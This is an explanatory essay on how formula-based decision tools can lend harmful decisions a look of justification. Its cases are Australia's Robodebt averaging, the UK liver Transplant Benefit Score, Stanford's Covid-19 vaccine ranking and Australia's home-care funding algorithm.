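# How decision-support models can make harmful decisions look justified

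## What it means for a decision to fit a model, and why that can mislead

Decision support is the use of a tool that scores, ranks, recommends or explains while a person or an office stays formally responsible for the decision. Hospitals use such tools to rank patients, insurers use them to estimate how much care to pay for, and welfare agencies use them to look for people they have overpaid. Each tool contains a formal model, an explicit procedure that turns recorded facts into a score or a recommendation. A formal model can be a points table on a sheet of paper or a trained neural network.

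Officials and firms often justify a decision by citing a model's output, such as that the applicant ranked fourth or that the claimant's income was over the limit. This fit-to-model justification shows that the decision agrees with the model's output, but not that the model is right about the case. The stated reason is usually true, which is a large part of why people accept it, but the decision can still seriously harm someone.

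*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, traces formal rules to bureaucracy, which arose partly to curb the whims and inconsistency of individual officials. An agency that automates its decisions may put a rule that people wrote, such as an eligibility test, into software. It may instead train a program to imitate past human judgements, such as teachers' essay grades. Or it may have a program search data for patterns that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. So a decision that "fits the model" may agree with a written rule, with what officials used to decide, or with a statistical pattern, without agreeing with the facts about a particular applicant.

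### A weighted sum

The simplest formal model for choosing between people is a weighted sum, S = Σ wᵢxᵢ. The agency multiplies a person's rating on each consideration, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, that sets how much that consideration counts relative to the others. It then adds up the results to get the person's score, S.

In an invented example, two people, A and B, compete for one care place. An agency rates each from 0 to 10 on need, expected benefit, and urgency.

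| Consideration | Weight | A's rating | B's rating | A's points | B's points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Need | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Benefit | 0.3 | 4 | 7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Urgency | 0.2 | 3 | 8 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 5.8 | 6.2 |

B gets the place. If A's family asks why, the agency can give a complete and honest account of the score, which anyone can check by hand. A got 1.5 more points than B for need, but B got 0.9 more for benefit and 1.0 more for urgency, so B finished 0.4 points ahead.

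Suppose that A lives alone and B shares a house with two adult children, but the form has no field for this. The agency's account is still accurate, yet A may be the person who should have had the place. Asking for a fuller explanation of the score would not help the family, because the agency could print every weight and rating without showing that A lives alone. The 0.4-point lead also depends on weights that someone chose, and another defensible set could put A first.

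Three questions are tangled together here:

- Did the tool apply its rules correctly?
- Do the rules track what matters?
- Is the decision right for this person?

Applying a model correctly means getting the arithmetic, code and data entry right, and errors there can do terrible harm. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of buggy software that contributed to the convictions of hundreds of British postmasters for theft or fraud over some twenty years. But a tool can also apply a worthless rule without error. The same chapter uses a distinction from the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between rules that officials apply inconsistently and rules that have no good basis. A coach who always picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is consistent, but his choices are still arbitrary because shoe colour doesn't help him win races.

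Whether a decision is right is also a separate question from whether the rule behind it is good. A sound rule can fail an unusual person, and the coach will sometimes pick the fastest runner by luck. Showing that a decision fits the model shows only that the rules were applied correctly. This justification misleads when the listener, or the official who gives it, thinks it also shows that the rules are good and that this person got what they should have.

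### What formal models do well

These problems do not make unaided judgement the safer choice. Psychologists have compared "clinical" prediction, where an expert combines the facts mentally, with "mechanical" prediction, where a formula or table combines them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 such studies of health and human behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts did in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two methods performed similarly. The pattern held across different tasks and for both experienced and inexperienced judges.

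Even the many near-ties favour the formula, since it usually costs less than an expert's time. Unlike people, a formula also always gives the same answer for the same inputs. An agency that replaced its points table with case-by-case impressions would probably make more mistakes and have a harder time finding them.

The studies compared predictions with something researchers could check, such as a diagnosis or a later outcome. Checking a model against what later happened to people is called validation. The finding favours formulas that can pass such a check, so it does not justify using a formula that nobody has tested. It also cannot settle whether need should have a weight of 0.5 and urgency 0.2 in the care-place example, because those weights express a view about who should come first, which no later event can confirm.

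Paul Meehl, the psychologist who opened this debate in the 1950s, also saw that even a good formula should sometimes be set aside. Suppose an equation puts the chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent, but the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then disregard the equation. A decision that departs from a tool's recommendation in this way is called an override. Defenders of formulas reply that people see such exceptions too often, and that most of the exceptions they make turn out worse than following the rule. Both points can be true. Officials need overrides to account for facts like the broken leg, but allowing them to override on a hunch loses much of the benefit of using a formula.

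### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best documented cases of correct arithmetic leading to wrong conclusions about people. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, ran the automated programme between 2015 and 2019 under the official name Online Compliance Intervention. It aimed to recover overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefit. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal inquiry into six people involved in the scheme, describes how it worked. The department took a person's annual income from tax office records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of that year. It then compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.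 If they could not, it demanded repayment.

Suppose someone on benefit earned A$1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a year, or A$20,800 in total, and nothing for the remaining 13. The calculation spreads the A$20,800 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives A$800 in each. This person truthfully reported no earnings for the second half of the year, but now appears to have hidden A$800 in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$10,400 altogether. The debt itself would depend on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. The example assumes the employer recorded the job as lasting the full year. According to the extracts in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department often averaged over whatever period of employment the employer had stated.

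Average income served here as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Entitlement depended on income in the given fortnight. The two figures agree for someone on a steady salary but often differ for casual workers. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, points out that students fare badly too, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. It also counts more than 20 amendments to social security law since 1980 that encouraged people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, and with it the kind of earnings that made the proxy fail.

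The department turned the output into a reason for its decisions by shifting the burden of proof to recipients. Tax records and an average cannot establish that a person earned A$800 in the first week of March. The department used the gap as grounds to infer earnings and left the recipient to disprove them. The advocacy group Self-Employed Australia has published an extract from the later public inquiry in which this is called unreasonable, because people had to prove their earnings from as long as five years earlier, when nobody had given them reason to expect the question. If a person had thrown away old payslips and could not answer, the department proceeded as though the average had been confirmed.

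Many people could have seen the error, including recipients, who knew what they had earned. In 2014, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, objected that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A director shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

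In November 2014, lawyers also told the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", in words quoted by LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The public inquiry found no evidence that the advice itself reached the Department of Human Services at that time. The policy department's position did reach the social services minister in a February 2015 brief, which acknowledged, on the inquiry's reading, that averaging would need a change in the law and would probably misstate people's actual fortnightly income. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle.

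Public criticism grew at the end of 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The policy department gave him the 2014 advice and new advice from 2017 that no new law was necessary because the scheme had changed since 2014. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements, and the department resumed a programme it had paused in January for repairs. When he raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, the answer, in the extracts from Self-Employed Australia, was that averaging relied on the best evidence available.

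Tribunals did not stop it either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous first-tier decisions while the scheme continued. Even if one recipient won, the next recipient's debt would be calculated the same way. The practice ended because the Solicitor-General, the government's own senior counsel, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. The government then stopped raising debts on averages alone, cancelled the existing demands and undertook to repay what it had collected.

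The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. It also found that the explanation given to the Ombudsman in 2017 was false, that the 2017 legal advice was wrong, and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote the advice had influenced it. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" and wrote of dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of legal foundation. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three known suicides.

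Some of those involved disputed their part in this. Scott Morrison, the minister in 2015 and later prime minister, testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice when a recipient did not respond and there was no other evidence. Holmes rejected that evidence as untrue and referred him and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the commission cleared Morrison and three of the officials of corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the policy department while the 2015 Cabinet submission was being prepared. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it judged the admissible evidence too weak for a criminal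 case.

Compensation has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government settled a class action in 2020. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* puts the terms at more than A$720 million for unlawfully claimed debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation, covering 400,000 people. The plaintiffs appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, from which about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. In the following months, the company that financed the lawsuit appealed against a ruling that had halved its A$71 million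 commission, Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. The government was also preparing a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for paying them.

### Four ways an error gains standing

An official's error can end when the official leaves, but an error built into a model keeps recurring, and each recurrence looks like routine administration. People also tend to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. An error can enter a model, or come to look justified afterwards, in four ways.

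**A missing consideration** is a fact that would change the decision but has no field in the model. A's living alone is the invented example. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a real one, from a system that decided who qualified for a state-funded caregiver. In the field for foot problems, the assessor recorded that a person had none, because the person was an amputee. The entry was accurate, but a human reading the file would have seen the absurdity at once. Auditing the calculation will never reveal this fault, because the calculation contains no trace of it. Someone has to talk to the person or look at them, and have the authority to act on what they learn.

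With a **bad weight or proxy**, the model includes the consideration but weights it wrongly or measures something else in its place. Robodebt's averages are one example. Another is a US health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Its forecasts of spending were accurate, but black patients were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending, so a ranking by spending understated how much care black patients needed. Validation can catch this if it compares the score with need itself, but a check against spending would have made the algorithm look sound.

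An official who knows which result is wanted can raise a weight, drop a field or move a threshold until the model produces it. Every later decision then fits the model, and the calculation that the applicant sees is correct. The change can't be detected from the current version alone, so an investigator needs the earlier version, the date of the change and the reasons people gave for it at the time. Robodebt is similar but not quite an example, because there is no finding that officials tuned the formula towards particular people. The Royal Commission did read the February 2015 brief as tying averaging to the programme's promised scale of 866,857 interventions and about A$1 billion in savings. On that reading, the savings target influenced the choice of method, since checking what each person had actually earned each fortnight would have been much slower.

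Sometimes a decision, or a whole practice, comes first and somebody composes the argument for it later. *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the policy department's legal team sought advice in September 2017 to justify averaging as the scheme was already using it, while others were questioning whether it was lawful. A late argument can still be sound, since some existing practices are legal. But asking for legal support is a poor way to test whether it exists, and a reader who sees only the finished advice, without the dates and the instructions to the lawyers, cannot tell that they knew the desired answer beforehand. The instructions behind the 2014 advice were missing from the Ombudsman's investigation. They would have shown that the lawyers had considered essentially the same scheme that was then running.

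The four can also combine. Robodebt relied on a bad proxy, and the later argument kept the proxy in use for two more years.

### How an algorithm works, and why its decision is correct

A common remedy for these problems is transparency, which lets people examine how an algorithm works, but some philosophers now argue that people should ask instead for justifiability, an account that lets them understand why a decision is correct, if it is correct. A decision is correct when it meets the standards that fit the setting. For a medical treatment, those include whether the likely result suits the patient's priorities. The distinction rests on an older one between the reasons why someone acted and the reasons that make an act right. A program can reach the right answer through a factor that has no bearing on why it is right, just as a person can do the right thing from a bad motive.

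A hypothetical cancer patient might gain a few more years from chemotherapy, but with mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor leans towards chemotherapy, while a decision-support tool recommends palliative care, partly because his ethnic group correlates with several things that matter in his case. Palliative care does suit him better. Food is central to his culture, and he sees little point in living without meals shared with his community. His doctor has overlooked this. He and his doctor could see why the advice is good if someone reminded them how much these meals matter to him. If the hospital instead told him that his ethnicity affected the score, he would learn how the tool works but might reject good advice in disgust.

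So far the distinction is hard to dispute, and it describes the care-place example exactly. The agency explained the score transparently to A's family but never justified the decision to them, and perhaps no justification existed.

The same philosophers go further and hold that justifiability makes transparency unnecessary. They imagine an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model that writes an argument for each one. The argument need not match how the first model reached its recommendation. The obvious worry is that the second model would produce excuses. Suppose a lender's opaque model turns down black applicants with credit scores under 720 but white applicants only under 660, while the second model gives a reasonable-sounding ground every time. A banker who reads one file at a time won't notice the double standard. The philosophers reply that auditors should compare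 the stated grounds across many files, where it will show, and that reading the code wouldn't settle whether the model is fair anyway. They add that an argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a bad inference, or leave out something that defeats it, and that an expert can catch the flaw.

The method has trouble with omissions. An argument for giving B the place can be true and valid throughout but leave out that A lives alone, and a reader will notice the omission only if he already knows that fact. The method has a fair chance of catching the omission when the decision-maker knows the person well, as a doctor may. It has much less chance when the decision-maker is an official with a thousand files and a form with three fields.

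Robodebt also shows why transparency is still useful. A casual worker who learned that the department had divided a year's pay by 26 could see straight away what had gone wrong and what evidence would help them contest the debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that, where government automates decisions, departments should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Publishing the method would have let people who knew how casual workers earn their money examine it years before the Solicitor-General did, although it would not have made averaging lawful or accurate.

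## Formulas for allocating livers and vaccines

Robodebt was meant to recover money, whereas two medical formulas were meant to share out scarce livers and vaccines according to need, benefit and fairness. Few people would object to that aim. One formula has ranked patients for liver transplants in the United Kingdom since 2018. The other ranked staff at Stanford Medicine, a university hospital system in California, for the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020. Each gave low scores to a group that its stated aims seemed to favour.

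### The Transplant Benefit Score

According to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, livers from dead donors went to transplant centres by geographic zone before 2018, and each centre then offered them to patients by estimated need. In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to look for a replacement that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joins it.

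The health service considered three goals for allocating livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. Ranking by need gives the liver to the sickest patient. Ranking by utility gives it to the person likely to live longest afterwards, who is usually less sick. Ranking by benefit gives it to the person whose life the transplant would extend the most. Different people would get the liver under each goal, and the service chose benefit.

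The National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. It covers livers from donors who died through brain injury, and most of the patients it ranks are adults with chronic liver disease or a liver cancer called hepatocellular carcinoma. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each of these patients in the country. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and if they decline, it passes to the next. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped are outside the scheme and go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

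The score is a subtraction. Let S₁(t) be the chance that a patient would be alive t years after receiving this liver, and S₀(t) the chance that the same patient would be alive at that point without a transplant. The area under each curve is an expected length of life, so

Score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt

The first term represents utility and the second represents need. A patient who would probably survive for years without a transplant has a large second term and so a low score. The British Liver Trust gives patients a simpler version, the difference between their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant.

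The calculation uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia and colleagues, The Lancet, 2023). They include the donor's age and blood group and the patient's latest test results. Because a patient's score depends partly on the donor, it changes from one liver to the next. Allen and colleagues used national registry records to build one statistical model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant. They then simulated who would have received livers among patients whose records they had not used to build the models.

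### The five-year limit

Both integrals have an upper limit of 5, so the score counts only the next five years of life. A fourth year of survival after the operation counts in full, but a sixth adds nothing to the score.

The patients and figures below are invented. Both are waiting for the same liver.

| | 30-year-old | 60-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected years of life without a transplant | 10 | 3 |
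| Expected years of life with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **25** | **12** |
| Expected years within the next five, without | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Expected years within the next five, with | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **0.7** | **1.9** |

The transplant would give the younger patient more than twice as many extra years, but the liver goes to the 60-year-old. The younger patient would probably survive most of the five years without a transplant, and nearly all the years it adds for them come later. The older patient would still come first if the limit were extended to ten years. On reasonable assumptions about how the two patients fare in years six to ten, the counted gain would be about 5.0 years for the older patient and 2.6 for the younger.

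The developers used five-year gain as a proxy for lifetime gain because they had much more data on the first five years after a transplant than on later ones. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of recipients survive five years, so expected survival with a transplant over those five years is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients. The formula subtracts each patient's need from this nearly constant number, so the ranking depends mostly on need. Yet the main argument for replacing the old need-based system was that the new one would account for survival after the operation.

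There is a reasonable case for putting the 60-year-old first, because that patient may die within three years and the 30-year-old can probably wait for another liver. The score compares a transplant now with never having one, although someone who misses one liver usually stays on the list for the next. But this argument supports ranking by need, and NHS Blood and Transplant had a further aim. In *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a short public statement of the scheme's aims, it said it expected to increase the life-years gained from donated livers as well as reduce deaths on the list. Telling a patient that somebody else had the higher predicted benefit is a fit-to-model justification, because it is true of the score but most people would take "benefit" to cover more than five years.

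In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned in formal comments that the limit would understate what younger patients stood to gain. It added that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, while children and small adults had some priority under the existing system. It is not clear why the developers kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues, who reproduce the comments, suggest that the developers may not have realised how large the effect would be.

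Later evidence suggests that the effect is large. In *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) note that livers shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. They modelled the effect of age and found that the score predicts more benefit from a transplant as patients get older. Some older patients who were not ill enough to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe and urgent disease. PSC Support, a charity that represents people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, quotes this result in its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025).

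The Financial Times had brought the matter to public attention in November 2023. Its investigation quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. That is one clinician's judgement and a stronger claim than the modelling study's. In August 2023, agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reported that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the five-year limit.

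### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

The score's model of survival on the waiting list also predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer than an otherwise identical patient without it. Longer predicted survival on the list counted as less need, so adding cancer to a patient's record could lower their score. Nobody could defend this as a choice between kinds of fairness. Attia and colleagues noted in 2023 that patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because of Covid-19.

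The absurd result probably arose because the developers used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, each based on a different group of people. The patients behind the cancer equations may have been younger or healthier in other respects. Each set of equations could look sensible to someone reading its coefficients, and the problem appeared only when researchers ran the same simulated patients through both.

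Narayanan and colleagues compare this with an older model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications from pneumonia. That pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the good results. In the pneumonia case, researchers caught the mistake before anyone used the model.

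Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023), transplant clinicians in Leeds and London, disputed part of the criticism of the liver score in their reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's comment beneath the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This is a medical reason for not rushing some cancer patients into surgery, but it doesn't make it plausible that having cancer lengthens a person's life. A score that happens to delay the right patients for a false reason will also delay patients who shouldn't have to wait.

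NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023, after discussion by its monitoring committee, it changed the equations for patients without cancer so that being in hospital no longer affected their scores, but it kept the five-year limit.

### Deaths on the waiting list

NHSBT defends the scheme by saying that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that around 700 people were waiting for a liver at any time and that 69 had died waiting in the previous year.

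There is evidence that the scheme helped. Allen and colleagues found that in its first two years, deaths on the list fell significantly and patients lived longer from the day they joined it, with no loss of survival after the operation. Attia and colleagues criticised how the score treats age in their 2024 study, but noted as background that short-term mortality on the list had fallen and that death rates had become equal across the age range. The second change suggests that the old system had been worse for older patients.

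The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports the share of adult patients who died on the list or left it because their condition had worsened. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent did so within a year of joining the list. Since then, the one-year share has varied between 6 and 12 per cent from one period to another. The two-year share was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and has been 9 to 14 per cent since.

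These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of the score, because national sharing replaced regional sharing at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that a national list, together with a better measure of need, explains any lives saved. If they are right, NHSBT could remove the bias against younger patients without losing the improvement. A fall in total deaths cannot show whether the scheme adds the most years of life, because a death at 30 and a death at 65 count equally toward the total.

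NHSBT commissioned a full review of the scheme, which reached a late draft in September 2025. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply to that draft, the review committee recommended a score based on need that includes quality-of-life measures as well as blood tests and does not use age as an unadjusted variable. The committee also wanted an appeals process and a tool that people could use to calculate priority scores. PSC Support agreed, but complained that some changes advisers had already accepted had still not been made after more than five years.

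The committee had finished its work by the end of 2025, and Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study that criticised the treatment of younger patients. The recommendations had not yet become rules, so the Transplant Benefit Score was still in use at the start of 2026.

### Stanford's first 5,000 doses

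Stanford's formula was much simpler. It was a set of human-written rules with no machine learning, according to PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*. It ranked employees for vaccination by their total points. The aim was to vaccinate those at the highest risk from Covid-19 first.

MIT Technology Review obtained and published a diagram of the formula. According to Government Technology, the formula gave points to employees who were 65 and over or 25 and under. It also gave points based on how common Covid-19 was among people in an employee's job and department, and the state health department's guidelines affected the score too.

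The formula worked badly for Stanford's residents, who are medical school graduates still in training. They move between departments and had no fixed "location" in the staff records. *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (Palo Alto Online, 2020) reported a chief resident's email saying that they therefore received zero points for location. The formula scored a blank location the same as no exposure, when it should have meant that Stanford did not know the resident's exposure. A resident might have spent the week in several wards with infected patients.

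The same email said that residents had lost points because they were young. That fits the published age bands. Most US medical school graduates are over 25 and few residents are near 65, so most residents would have qualified for neither age bonus.

Stanford's council of chief residents wrote in a letter of 17 December that the first round of vaccinations included seven residents and fellows (doctors in more advanced training), according to The Verge's *Stanford algorithm decided to vaccinate only seven of its frontline COVID-19 workers* (2020). Stanford had about 1,300 residents, according to Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, a copy of ProPublica's first report. ProPublica wrote of the first 5,000 people in line, while BigDATAwire (2020) took 5,000 doses to be enough for 2,500 people at two doses each. Either way,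 residents and fellows were a tiny share of the round. That same week, Stanford had asked residents to volunteer for intensive care because it expected a surge of Covid-19 patients.

The chief residents also wrote that some senior faculty on the list had worked from home since March without seeing patients in person. KQED quotes their complaint that the leadership was "pointing to an error in an algorithm meant to ensure equity". More than 200 residents and fellows protested on the morning of 18 December. A Stanford representative, Tim Morrison, told them, "There's problems with our algorithm", and some of the crowd shouted abuse at the algorithm. One neurology resident said that people make algorithms and that a flawed one was no defence, in a report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2020).

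She was right about this case. Whoever wrote the rules decided that location should earn points, and somebody had to decide how many points a blank would earn. Blaming "the algorithm" also leaves out what happened after it produced the list. SorryWatch's *Why would we second guess the algorithm*, a blog post about the apology, says that administrators had realised by 15 December that most residents and fellows were missing. The residents alleged that when they raised the problem, the vaccine task force didn't change the list. If both accounts are correct, people who knew the output was wrong left it unchanged for several days. According to the article that PBS carried, Stanford didn't answer when STAT, a health news outlet, asked what had gone wrong with the formula.

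Niraj Sehgal, chief medical officer of Stanford Health Care, apologised for how the allocation had gone. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that by 24 December Stanford had replaced the original formula with a method that put more weight on exposure to Covid-19 in clinical work.

### Arguing with a formula and arguing with a doctor

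A patient who thinks a surgeon has chosen badly can ask why. The surgeon must then give a reason specific to that patient, which another surgeon can dispute. When a formula determines the choice, the reasons come from a committee that considered patients in general years earlier, and the patient's doctor may have no power to revisit them.

Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old patient at the centre of the Financial Times investigation, learned of the Transplant Benefit Score by accident. She has several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. Narayanan and colleagues recount that her liver doctors didn't know even the basics of the score, that no doctor could override it, and that she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, it repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

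The moral reasoning behind a formula can make it harder to challenge than a single doctor's choice, because someone who objects to the liver score can seem to be objecting to saving lives. Any change that moves younger patients up also moves other seriously ill people down. The people in charge can therefore always answer that somebody has to lose, which is true but would be equally true of a much worse formula.

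A formula can also hide a moral choice among technical ones. Narayanan and colleagues observe that no committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and that any number it chose would meet fierce objections. Calculations based on survival data let members agree without having that argument. The five-year limit helped determine how young patients ranked against old ones, though it looked like a decision about which data to use. NHSBT's public material prominently listed the score's 28 inputs, but that list didn't show that the score ignored everything after year five.

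In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply the case for justifiability over transparency to organ allocation. They think a morally satisfactory distribution of organs matters more than transparency. A patient who knows only their own score cannot judge the distribution, because a bias against an age group becomes visible only when someone compares many patients.

An explicit formula, on the other hand, gives critics something to test. According to a post on a BMJ medical ethics blog, algorithms force people to state their values and how much each should count. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team built a web page that calculates the liver score, and Meredith used it to see how strongly age affected the result. Nobody could test a surgeon's unstated preference for older patients this way. Even so, PSC Support wants doctors to keep their discretion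 over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until a new system has proved fair. It calls this discretion a lifeline for some of the patients the score disadvantages. Discretion can help a patient a formula has missed, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether doctors use it fairly.

The error in Stanford's vaccine list came to light much faster than the one in the liver formula. Stanford's residents worked together and knew who was treating infected patients, so they could see within days that the list made no sense. They could also protest as a group outside the offices of the people responsible. Patients waiting for a liver are scattered across the country and mostly strangers to one another. Their warning in 2015 came before there were any results to support it, and it took a patient's chance discovery, a public calculator and several academic studies to make the same case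 again.

NHSBT could act quickly when a fault didn't raise questions of values, such as what fairness between young and old requires. On 11 September 2019, an unexpected and untested change entered the liver scheme during an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes, altering how many patients appeared in the ranking. NHSBT removed the change eight days later.

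## Australia's home-care assessment tool

Since November 2025, Australian aged care assessors have been unable to override the algorithm that sets funding for help at home, much as doctors could not override the Transplant Benefit Score. An assessor interviews an older person who wants help and enters the answers in a digital form called the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm turns them into a level of funding. The money comes from Support at Home, a federal programme that aims partly to let people stay in their homes instead of moving into residential care. At the end of June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

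### From interview to funding level

The interview covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs, and how urgently the person needs help. If the answers call for it, the assessor also applies one or more of 11 standard scales. The scales in a 2023 trial of the tool included a mobility index, two incontinence scales, a depression scale for older people and a cognitive assessment for Indigenous Australians. Researchers have validated each scale separately, which gives reason to trust the depression scale as a measure of depression, for example, but doesn't show that the combined answers lead to the right amount of funding.

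Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe the funding algorithm as having three layers. The first identifies what the person can and cannot do. The second assesses how far existing help meets the person's needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

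The first two layers appear in the Aged Care Rules 2025, which set the legal criteria for each level. The Rules omit the third layer, which consists of regression equations (statistical formulas that estimate from data how much each factor adds), so people could not have calculated their own level from the Rules alone.

A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.

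Funding has eight levels, from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. If the algorithm places someone one level too low, the person loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on the level, or roughly A$100 to A$385 worth of care a week.

### Expert estimates in place of outcomes

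To find out whether level 4 is enough for a certain kind of person, researchers would need to see what care such people received and how they fared. The article in the Hindustan Times calls this the gold standard and finds no public evidence that anyone has done it for the Integrated Assessment Tool. Instead, experts gave scores estimating how much support someone with a given set of answers would need. An algorithm built this way can closely match expert opinion and still be wrong wherever the experts were. The experts may also have disagreed with one another.

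According to the article, each of the 11 scales has its own error rate, and these errors compound when the tool combines the scales. Some errors could cancel out. Comparing the tool's results with outcomes would show which effect is larger.

The department's trial began in April 2023, lasted three months and produced 22,002 assessments. A consultancy, Taylor Fry, reviewed the data but not the algorithm. Its heavily qualified opinion is among the papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing. Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them. It thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before funding depended on it. Its remit did not include judging whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it urged the department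 to validate the data further before acting on its advice.

Taylor Fry also found that some parts of the assessment had little data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or at most 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of each incontinence scale, probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for taking them. Few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors that the tests were important.

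### Removing the override

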